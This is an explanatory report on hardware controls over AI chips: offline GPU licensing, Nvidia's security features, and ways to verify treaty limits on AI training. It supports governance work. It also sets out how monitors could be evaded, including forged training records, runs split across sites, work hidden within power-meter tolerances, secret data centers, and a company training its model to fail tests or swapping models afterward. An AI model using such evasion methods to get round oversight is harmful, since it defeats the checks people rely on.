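Offline licensing is a proposal to let a GPU run at full speed only while it has a valid licence, which is a small file signed by a regulator. When the licence runs out, the GPU stops or slows down. The GPU doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner can deliver the file by any route. The Chip Security Act would help officials find a GPU but wouldn't turn it off. If investigators traced GPU 417 from the data center in Malaysia to Shenzhen, it could still train models there at full speed unless it also needed a licence.

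CNAS and RAND outlined the idea in January 2024. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) then presented a minimal design that Nvidia might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

### Petrie's design

Petrie doesn't name the regulator, but argues that it shouldn't be the chip's manufacturer, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute the licences. According to Knight (2024), CNAS suggested that a government or an international body issue them.

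Each licence contains a device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If GPU 417 is an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence lasts:

10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 billion ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

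The process would work like this:

1. The cloud company sends the regulator GPU 417's device ID. If the data center has no internet connection, someone can email the ID from elsewhere.
2. The regulator approves the company and signs licence 12 for GPU 417.
3. After secure boot, the GPU checks the signature and the device ID. It also checks that 12 is higher than the number of any licence it has already used.
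4. The GPU records licence 12 as used and adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the GPU runs. After 6.8 days it reaches zero, and the GPU halts and looks for licence 13.
6. If it doesn't find one, it asks for a new licence and does no more work until it gets one.

The signature covers the whole file, so the company can't change 417 to 418 or increase the allowance. The GPU gets the regulator's public key from its firmware. Nvidia signs that firmware, so it could replace the regulator's key. A foreign government would therefore have to trust both Nvidia and the regulator.

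*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also allows for a GPU to keep running at reduced capacity instead of halting completely, which would be safer for a hospital in the middle of analysing scans.

The licence doesn't depend on where the GPU is. If the company sold GPU 417 with two unused licences, the buyer in Shenzhen could use it for almost two weeks, and for longer if the company kept applying for new licences and forwarding them. To prevent this, the regulator would have to discover the sale and stop signing licences. It could require each GPU to pass a location check before each renewal, and refuse to renew the licence of any GPU that failed.

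### Stopping the reuse of licences

If the owner could erase the GPU's record of licence 12, the GPU would accept that licence again. Ordinary flash memory isn't safe enough for this record, because an owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterward. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which the GPU can set but never reset. He guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds available. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, the GPU could run for:

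100 × 6.8 days = 680 days

That is less than two years. The GPU also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses up a licence. For the GPU to keep running for five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and more if the GPU restarted often. But longer licences give a smuggler more time to use the GPU before it needs a new one.

Petrie's alternative needs no permanent record. The GPU generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs an approval containing that number, so old approvals don't work. This also prevents owners from stockpiling approvals, but they would need a reply from the regulator after every restart. In the version with fuses, the regulator could limit stockpiling by requiring signed evidence that a GPU had used its earlier licences.

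### What Hopper and Blackwell already have

Petrie infers from an H100 product brief that the chip has all the features he considers essential, though he notes that the amount of free space in its secure memory is unknown. The brief supports a narrower conclusion, because the passage he quotes describes the external security chip and the firmware in the card's flash memory. A licence check might instead belong in the GSP's resource manager, which comes with the driver, and no public document shows that the GPU rejects older signed versions of that program. The external chip may also hold the record of the oldest permitted firmware, in which case the GPU might not be able to store used licence numbers there.

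| What the design needs | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Documented | Documented |
| Unique key | Documented | Documented |
| Protection against older firmware | Documented for flash memory on H100 cards with the external chip; **undocumented** for firmware from the driver | A stated aim of confidential computing mode; details **undocumented** |
| Permanent memory for used licences | Free space **undocumented** | Free space **undocumented** |
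| Tamper-resistant counter or clock | Usage counters exist; tamper resistance **undocumented** | Tamper resistance **undocumented** |
| Signed evidence of licence use | Signed reports exist, but **no documented** licence entry | Signed reports exist, but **no documented** licence entry |
| Licence check that stops the GPU | **None documented** | **None documented** |

The H100's counters already record arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. RAND suggests adding logic that compares their readings with a maximum set by a licence. An attacker might tamper with the wires that carry a meter's signal, so Petrie proposes checking several meters against one another. If the readings differed, the GPU would cancel its remaining allowance.

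Nvidia would have to add the missing licence check. Petrie roughly estimates that this would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He thinks it would probably be simpler than developing the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads.

Nvidia could install the new firmware on new GPUs and block older versions at the factory. For GPUs already sold, Petrie suggests a legal duty to update, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures might persuade a cloud company to update, but smugglers can ignore them, so a licensing rule would do little about GPUs already in China.

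Petrie acknowledges that a physical attack could defeat the firmware version. In his later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each future chip would contain thousands of small security blocks. Each block would check the licence and control some essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Ansari puts each block at under 40,000 transistors. At that size, 5,000 blocks would need fewer than 200 million transistors, less than 0.25% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nvidia can't add these blocks to finished Hopper or Blackwell GPUs.

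### Why revocation isn't an off-switch

When Nvidia revokes a GPU's certificate, the GPU fails attestation, but the verifier's computer performs that check. No public document shows that the GPU looks up its own certificate status or stops computing after a revocation.

A smuggler could ignore a revoked certificate, but a GPU with an expired licence would not work until it received a new licence file that only the regulator could sign.

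### Foster's licensing bill

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting without proper authorization under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters described preventing unauthorized chips from starting as technically harder than tracking them. The Chip Security Act covers only location checks.

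Foster now plans to introduce a separate licensing bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, the bill is expected early in the year and would allow a chip to run only with a valid licence. Neither account says who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether the rule would apply to chips already sold. Unlike Petrie's meter, a check made only at start-up wouldn't stop a GPU that stayed on.

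Foster's party won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which improves the licensing bill's chances of a hearing. But the location bill took 19 months to reach the final defence package even though it doesn't stop any chip from working, so a licensing law will probably take longer.

### Nvidia's case and China's suspicion

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and provide supporting material, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). In a translation published by GMTEight, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was mature. Those claims don't show that Nvidia put the technology in the H20. The next day, Nvidia denied that its products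 had backdoors for remote access or control, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

Days later, Nvidia made a broader case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in kill switch, a control that lets someone else disable a device, creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and points out that CT scanners and air-traffic radar use its GPUs. It cites the security flaws that researchers found in the Clipper Chip, and compares buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia adds that phone owners can choose whether to turn on a feature that erases a lost phone, but they couldn't remove a switch built into a chip.

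Nvidia repeated in December 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches. This is consistent with Petrie's analysis, because the GPUs can lack a kill switch now even if Nvidia could add one later by signing new firmware. Nvidia's statement therefore offers little reassurance to a Chinese buyer worried about future updates.

Proponents had already answered some of these points. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) argued that hardware controls can be designed well or badly, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example. This security module in iPhones and MacBooks lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which helps deter theft. Petrie's design also differs from the hidden switch Nvidia describes, because buyers would know about the licence in advance and the regulator could decline to renew it but couldn't send a GPU a command to stop.

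That answers the objection about secrecy but not the parking-brake comparison, because the owner still couldn't refuse the control. A licence lets a government overrule the owner, while the Secure Enclave mainly protects the owner from thieves.

### Misuse, error and lost sales

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies only partly to Petrie's design. A thief with the regulator's signing key could issue licences, which would keep smuggled GPUs running rather than shut down legitimate ones. But if the thief got a company to load a licence with the highest possible number, the numbering rule would make the GPU reject every later licence. The firmware could prevent this by accepting only the next few numbers. An attacker could also block the delivery of new licences and wait for the old ones to expire.

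Governments could misuse the system. For example, the United States could let Malaysian companies' licences lapse during a trade dispute. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, in case one loses its key. But if six of nine regulators had to sign, any four could stop a GPU by refusing. A lower threshold would protect owners better against a hostile group of governments, but a thief would need fewer keys to forge a licence.

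The licences could also come to serve other purposes. Tim Fist of CNAS told Knight that a protocol could let developers deploy a model only after it passed a safety evaluation. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, critics of location checks feared that tracking would lead to more intrusive controls. Foster's plan gives that fear some support.

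Even without misuse, renewals would sometimes fail. Suppose that a company renews 10,000 licences every week and one renewal in 100,000 goes wrong:

10,000 × 52 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 5 halted GPUs a year

If a training run needs all 10,000 GPUs at once, halting any one of them could interrupt the whole run. Petrie would let each GPU store several licences, which would give the company time to correct a mistake but also let a smuggler use the GPU for that much longer. Slowing a GPU instead of halting it would also limit the damage. Nvidia's examples of CT scanners and radar overstate the risk if the rule covers only export-controlled data-center GPUs, but a hospital renting an H100 could still lose service.

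The H20 case suggests that fear of remote shutdown might affect sales. Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had been urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so it is unclear how much this fear mattered.

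Nvidia has already lost most of the Chinese revenue that a licensing rule might have put at risk. It made $17 billion in sales in China, or 13% of its total, in the year to January 2025, according to Reuters. In the three months to October 2026, Eastland reports, it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, about 2% of its total revenue.

Sales elsewhere are now the larger concern. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that trade groups warn even a tracking requirement would help Chinese competitors. A licence that can stop a GPU would probably worry buyers more. Proponents instead expect licences to open markets. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening export rules only for less secure chips, and Petrie thinks licensing could allow sales to customers whom the rules would otherwise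 exclude. Such a customer might well accept a licence to get a GPU, but a company in France or Japan that can already buy one without a licence would gain nothing from the new risk.

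## Verifying treaty limits on AI training

An inspector checking a treaty limit on AI training needs evidence of what the GPUs computed. A licence can't provide this, because it can only limit how long a GPU runs.

Suppose that the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set an outright limit on training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so 10,000 of them at full speed would reach the 10²⁵ cap in:

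10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

Real training runs are less efficient. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take 29 days. A state could therefore easily break the cap between two annual inspections unless something recorded the computation.

### What an inspector has to know

The inspector needs to know which relevant chips each state has, what each chip ran, which chips worked on the same model, and whether the state has left anything out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides the problem similarly. Each state declares what AI computing capacity it has and how it was used, and the inspector checks that the declarations are accurate and complete. A state can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

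| What the inspector needs | What Nvidia's features offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant chips | Keys that identify each GPU that replies | GPUs that don't reply, and other companies' chips |
| What each chip ran | Signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and, from the CPU, of the virtual machine | The programs that the GPU runs later |
| Which chips worked together | Encrypted links among up to eight GPUs | A record that connects one server's work with another's |
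| Nothing left out | Secure boot, which could protect logging firmware | The logging firmware |

### Shavit's snapshots and training records

The best-known attempt to fill these gaps is Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It relies on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts step by step. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of them. The scheme works like this:

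1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
2. The chip hashes this snapshot. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The owner keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of all the weights at intervals.
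4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and collects their hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner supplies the record of the training run that produced the snapshot.
6. On computers that both sides trust, a program repeats a few short stretches of the run and checks that each leads from one saved copy of the weights to roughly the next.
7. The program reports whether the run stayed under the cap.

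Snapshots occur at random times so that the owner can't swap in harmless weights just before one. The inspector sees only hashes and a verdict, so the owner's model and data stay secret.

A snapshot of the weights from one chip can expose a whole training run. Even part of the weights contains millions of numbers, which a different run would be extremely unlikely to reproduce. The owner therefore has to present the real record of the run, which covers the work of every chip.

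The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip either. Suppose that a state has 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of about 10²⁵ operations over a year. At full speed, the run needs 314 of them, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being involved. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, an involved chip has a 95% chance of having logged at least one in the past month. Each inspection then has about a 0.298% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 771 inspections in a year all miss is:

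(1 − 0.00298)⁷⁷¹ ≈ 0.10

That gives the inspector a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit estimated that covering 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten now count 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If those were equally fast, covering them would take about 470 inspectors by the same arithmetic, which is still affordable for a treaty between major powers.

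A snapshot from before a training run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To reliably catch runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, an inspector would set the limit at half that number.

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have signed firmware and a key that could sign the hashes. Nvidia would have to write the logging firmware and make the GPUs reject older versions that lack logging. The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs put in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the program's compiled code as well, so the inspector's software can work out where the weights were.

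The hardest part is detecting a forged training record. Researchers have already fooled earlier checks, which were designed to prove who had trained a model. A state that breaks a treaty would be harder to catch, because it has the real record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Requiring the owner to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts would make forgery harder, because nobody can know at that point which weights a later snapshot will contain. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way, so it can't be logged in advance. This is a serious gap because AI companies now use reinforcement learning heavily.

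### What the later proposals add

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), written with IAPS, argues that security features on AI chips could reduce national security risks while protecting users' privacy, an approach CNAS calls "on-chip governance." For treaty verification, the report mainly offers a plan for making the hardware secure enough. CNAS expects that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection, and that it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. A treaty that depended on them would have to wait about five and a half to eight years from the start of that work.

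Baker and colleagues want the chip to sign more than Shavit does. In their on-chip scheme, a chip would issue a certificate for each job, stating for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. A limited open-source version already exists. For a training cap, the chip would also have to issue a certificate every time, and the owner would have to be unable to delete any. They would use a permanent form of secure boot that covers the operating system as well as the firmware. Secure boot on Nvidia's GPUs covers only the firmware, so the server's CPU would have to enforce the rest.

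They doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. According to Intel figures they cite, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. They also quote an encouraging example from CNAS, which notes that hackers used to bypass the iPhone's secure boot regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates. But Apple had a stronger commercial reason to fix its phones than Nvidia has to make chips that resist their owners.

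| Proposal | Nvidia features it could use now | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Signed firmware and the device identity key | Logging firmware, a block on older versions, and a reliable test for forged records |
| CNAS | The existing security features, as an extra precaution | Much stronger protection against physical attacks |
| Baker and colleagues' on-chip scheme | Secure boot and confidential computing mode | A certificate for every job, and hardware designs that both sides have checked |
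| Private model tests | Confidential computing mode and attestation | No hardware changes, but the two sides must agree on the test program |

### Testing a secret model

Private model tests are the most direct reuse of what Nvidia sells today. Suppose that the treaty also bans models that can help someone make a biological weapon. An American company won't give its model to a Chinese inspector, and the inspector won't reveal the test questions in advance, because the company could train the model to fail them. Confidential computing offers a way to run the test anyway:

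1. Both sides read and approve the code of a test program.
2. The program starts in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU in confidential computing mode.
3. Each side checks the combined CPU and GPU attestation.
4. The company sends its encrypted model and the inspector sends the encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only to the environment it has just checked.
5. The program runs the test and signs the result, together with hashes of the model and the test.

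The program should output only "pass" or "fail", because a longer output could leak parts of the model to the inspector or parts of the test to the company.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran in protected environments on ordinary CPUs in Amazon's cloud, not on Nvidia GPUs. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, each compressed to 4 bits because memory was limited. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic language.

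| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected CPU | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected CPU, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected Nvidia L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The protected CPU would need about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, while the GPU would need eight minutes. The protected CPU cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the unprotected CPU.

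Newer hardware removes most of that penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one, and wrote that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together. Since then, Asad and Grunseid have run a model with 229 billion parameters on eight protected B200s. Baker and colleagues also mention a pilot in which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. There seem to be no public cost figures for a complete private test on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, but the hardware is fast enough.

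The company could present a harmless model for the test and then use a different one. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues have the protected environment sign each answer it later gives to a user, along with the hash of the model that passed. This covers models that the company offers to the public through such an environment, but not models it uses only internally.

A private test also doesn't measure how much computation went into a model. A high score may suggest a large training run, but a better training method can reach the same score with less computation. To verify the cap, the two sides could run Shavit's check of the training record inside the protected environment and have it output only a one-word verdict. They should do this at a jointly guarded neutral site, because a state that holds the server could attack it physically.

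### Was it inference or training?

Suppose a Chinese data center declares that its GPUs do only inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. Even if all the attestation reports are valid, the inspector needs to complete several more steps before accepting the claim.

The GPU's report covers only its firmware, which can run both training and inference. The inspector therefore has to rely on the CPU's report and on a virtual machine limited to one fixed program. Someone has to read that program's source code and confirm that it never changes the model's weights. The inspector also needs evidence that the same program kept running on every GPU in the building until the next check.

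A data center could truthfully claim to run only inference and still contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights. Producing the attempts is inference, so the data center could do only that part and send the results to another site, which would update the weights. The treaty would have to say whether the operations in the first data center count toward the cap.

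Another approach is to classify the work from outside, using measurements such as power use or memory traffic. Baker and colleagues consider this a useful supplement but too coarse to verify a specific rule. Newer research cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that classifiers become less accurate when the operator disguises the work. Confidential computing mode also makes classification harder because it disables the GPU's performance counters.

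Shavit's snapshots would give better evidence, at least for inference. If a GPU logs the same weights in March and April, it probably wasn't training that model in between. But Shavit found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and proposed exempting some chips from logging until somebody finds one. Verification would then cover only the chips a state agreed to have monitored. A state with 100,000 GPUs that exempted 10% for climate research would have 10,000 unmonitored GPUs, enough to break the cap in a month.

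### Split jobs and hidden work in a known data center

Because confidential computing mode protects at most eight GPUs per virtual machine, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would use at least 1,250 virtual machines, each with its own reports. The reports could all be valid without showing that the machines were training one model.

A state could disguise a large training run as several small ones. For example, it could declare ten runs of 10²⁴ operations and start each from the previous run's final weights, for a total of 10²⁵. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights made by a known generator, so that the inspector can recompute them. A state could also divide a run among several companies, each using too few chips to stand out. The inspector would then have to sample all the companies in a country as if they were one.

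A power meter offers a check that doesn't rely on the chips, because every operation uses some energy and the meter can sit on the data center's electricity supply, outside any hardware the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much hidden work such a meter would miss.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. Suppose that a declared job has 100 operations, each of which could honestly use 2 or 3 joules. The inspector has to accept a reading of up to 300 joules. The operator does the job at 2 joules per operation, which leaves 100 joules, and uses them for secret operations that need only 1 joule each:

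(3 − 2) × 100 ÷ 1 = 100 hidden operations

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free. Using 8-bit integers loosens this limit, because an A100, Nvidia's main data-center GPU before the H100, processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. In half its time, it could do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations running full-time.

From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, an inspector with only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A schedule they designed to evade the meter hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the inspector can also restrict how the operator runs the chips and repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the worst-case limit falls to 0.059 times the declared capacity.

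If these figures held for H100s, a site with about 3,900 of them could hide more than a whole capped run from a simple meter in a month. Such a site can do 10²⁵ operations in that time. Under the strictest conditions, it could hide up to 5.9 × 10²³ operations a month, so it would need about 17 months to reach the cap. Power meters are therefore useful only together with other checks, and the method depends on the declared work having really taken place.

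### Undeclared chips

All these checks cover only data centers that the inspector knows about. A GPU in a secret data center never receives a challenge, and its fused key and signed firmware do not reveal that it exists.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of verification most likely to fail. They cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

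Satellites can find large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In the one study behind this estimate, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if the owner tries to hide the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

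How much this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach two of the proposed limits with its H100s running at 40% of full speed.

| H100s at the hidden site | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break a cap of 10²⁵ within a year, but to break a cap of 10²⁷ the state would have to hide close to 100,000 GPUs, which is much harder. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so negotiators would face pressure to lower the cap over time, and smaller hidden sites would then become dangerous.

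New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors at those few factories could count each new chip and track it to a declared data center. For Nvidia's chips, they could check the count against the keys the company has certified. New chips could also be built to require a licence to run, which would make them useless at a secret site.

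### Would China accept an American company's keys?

China would rely on Nvidia in different ways at home and abroad. For GPUs in China, the inspector would be American and might well trust Nvidia's signatures, while China would worry about spying and remote shutdown, as in the H20 case. For GPUs in the United States, China would be the inspector, and its evidence would come from a company subject to American law.

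China is therefore very unlikely to accept Nvidia-signed reports as its only evidence about American training runs, even if it checks them with its own software. The United States would have the same problem with chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the firms that have built or announced their own versions of confidential computing.

Two measures have been proposed to reduce dependence on the manufacturer. An agreed inspector could take over the power to approve firmware, if the chip allowed the manufacturer's old key to be cancelled. No public evidence shows that Hopper or Blackwell GPUs allow this. To look for hidden circuits, the two sides could take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one by one and compare them with the design. Nvidia would then have to disclose parts of the design to people working for the government of China, where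 some of its competitors are based.

Even then, some doubt would remain. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the methods for detecting tampering between design and production and concludes that no single one is sufficient. Replacing the chips is an alternative, but 4 million new H100-class GPUs would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, according to Baker and colleagues.

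### Joint modules, network taps and inspectors

The other way to avoid relying on Nvidia is to put the trusted equipment outside the GPU. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be easier to secure, because their designers don't have to sacrifice security for speed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, which would let others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two rival states could develop the processor together. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use one simple, open design for such devices and scan samples of the finished devices for anything added to that design. The strongest versions would require new hardware around the GPU, and the work is at an early stage. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on the idea in 2024.

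Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would instead monitor the cables between a data center and the outside world:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway, which hashes the contents of each message.
2. The gateway also changes the timing and some technical fields of each message, so that the operator can't use them for a secret code. The two sides generate the random numbers for this together, so neither can choose them.
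3. The inspector receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter sends the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaks.
4. The operator stores the original messages.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching messages to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

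No chip in this design needs the trust of both sides. If the operator has misreported one message in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks will find at least one false message with a probability of:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, or to sell its answers, without leaving a hash that doesn't match the declared work. It wouldn't stop the secret training itself. Guards would have to make sure nobody carried out a disk or laid another cable. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

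Taps on the links between GPUs would reveal more about what the GPUs are computing. They are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and Blackwell's confidential computing mode encrypts these links. A treaty that required both confidential computing and taps would need Nvidia to provide a way to share the keys.

| Approach | Works with existing GPUs? | Relies on Nvidia? | Main weakness |
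|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own features | Partly | Yes | They don't record what the GPU ran |
| Joint security modules | The strongest versions don't | Much less | Years of development |
| Network gateways | Yes | No | They miss work whose results stay inside |
| Inspectors and interviews | Yes | No | They depend on access and on people talking |

On-site inspection could start sooner than the other verification methods. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict system in which every AI chip sits in a building monitored by cameras and inspectors. The inspectors can have the power cut if they can't tell what the chips are doing. This needs no cooperation from Nvidia, but it is far more intrusive than a signed report, and either state might refuse it for its military data centers.

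Inspectors can also talk to staff. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model, and Google listed more than 1,200 to Gemini. A secret project of that size would have trouble keeping everyone quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the research.
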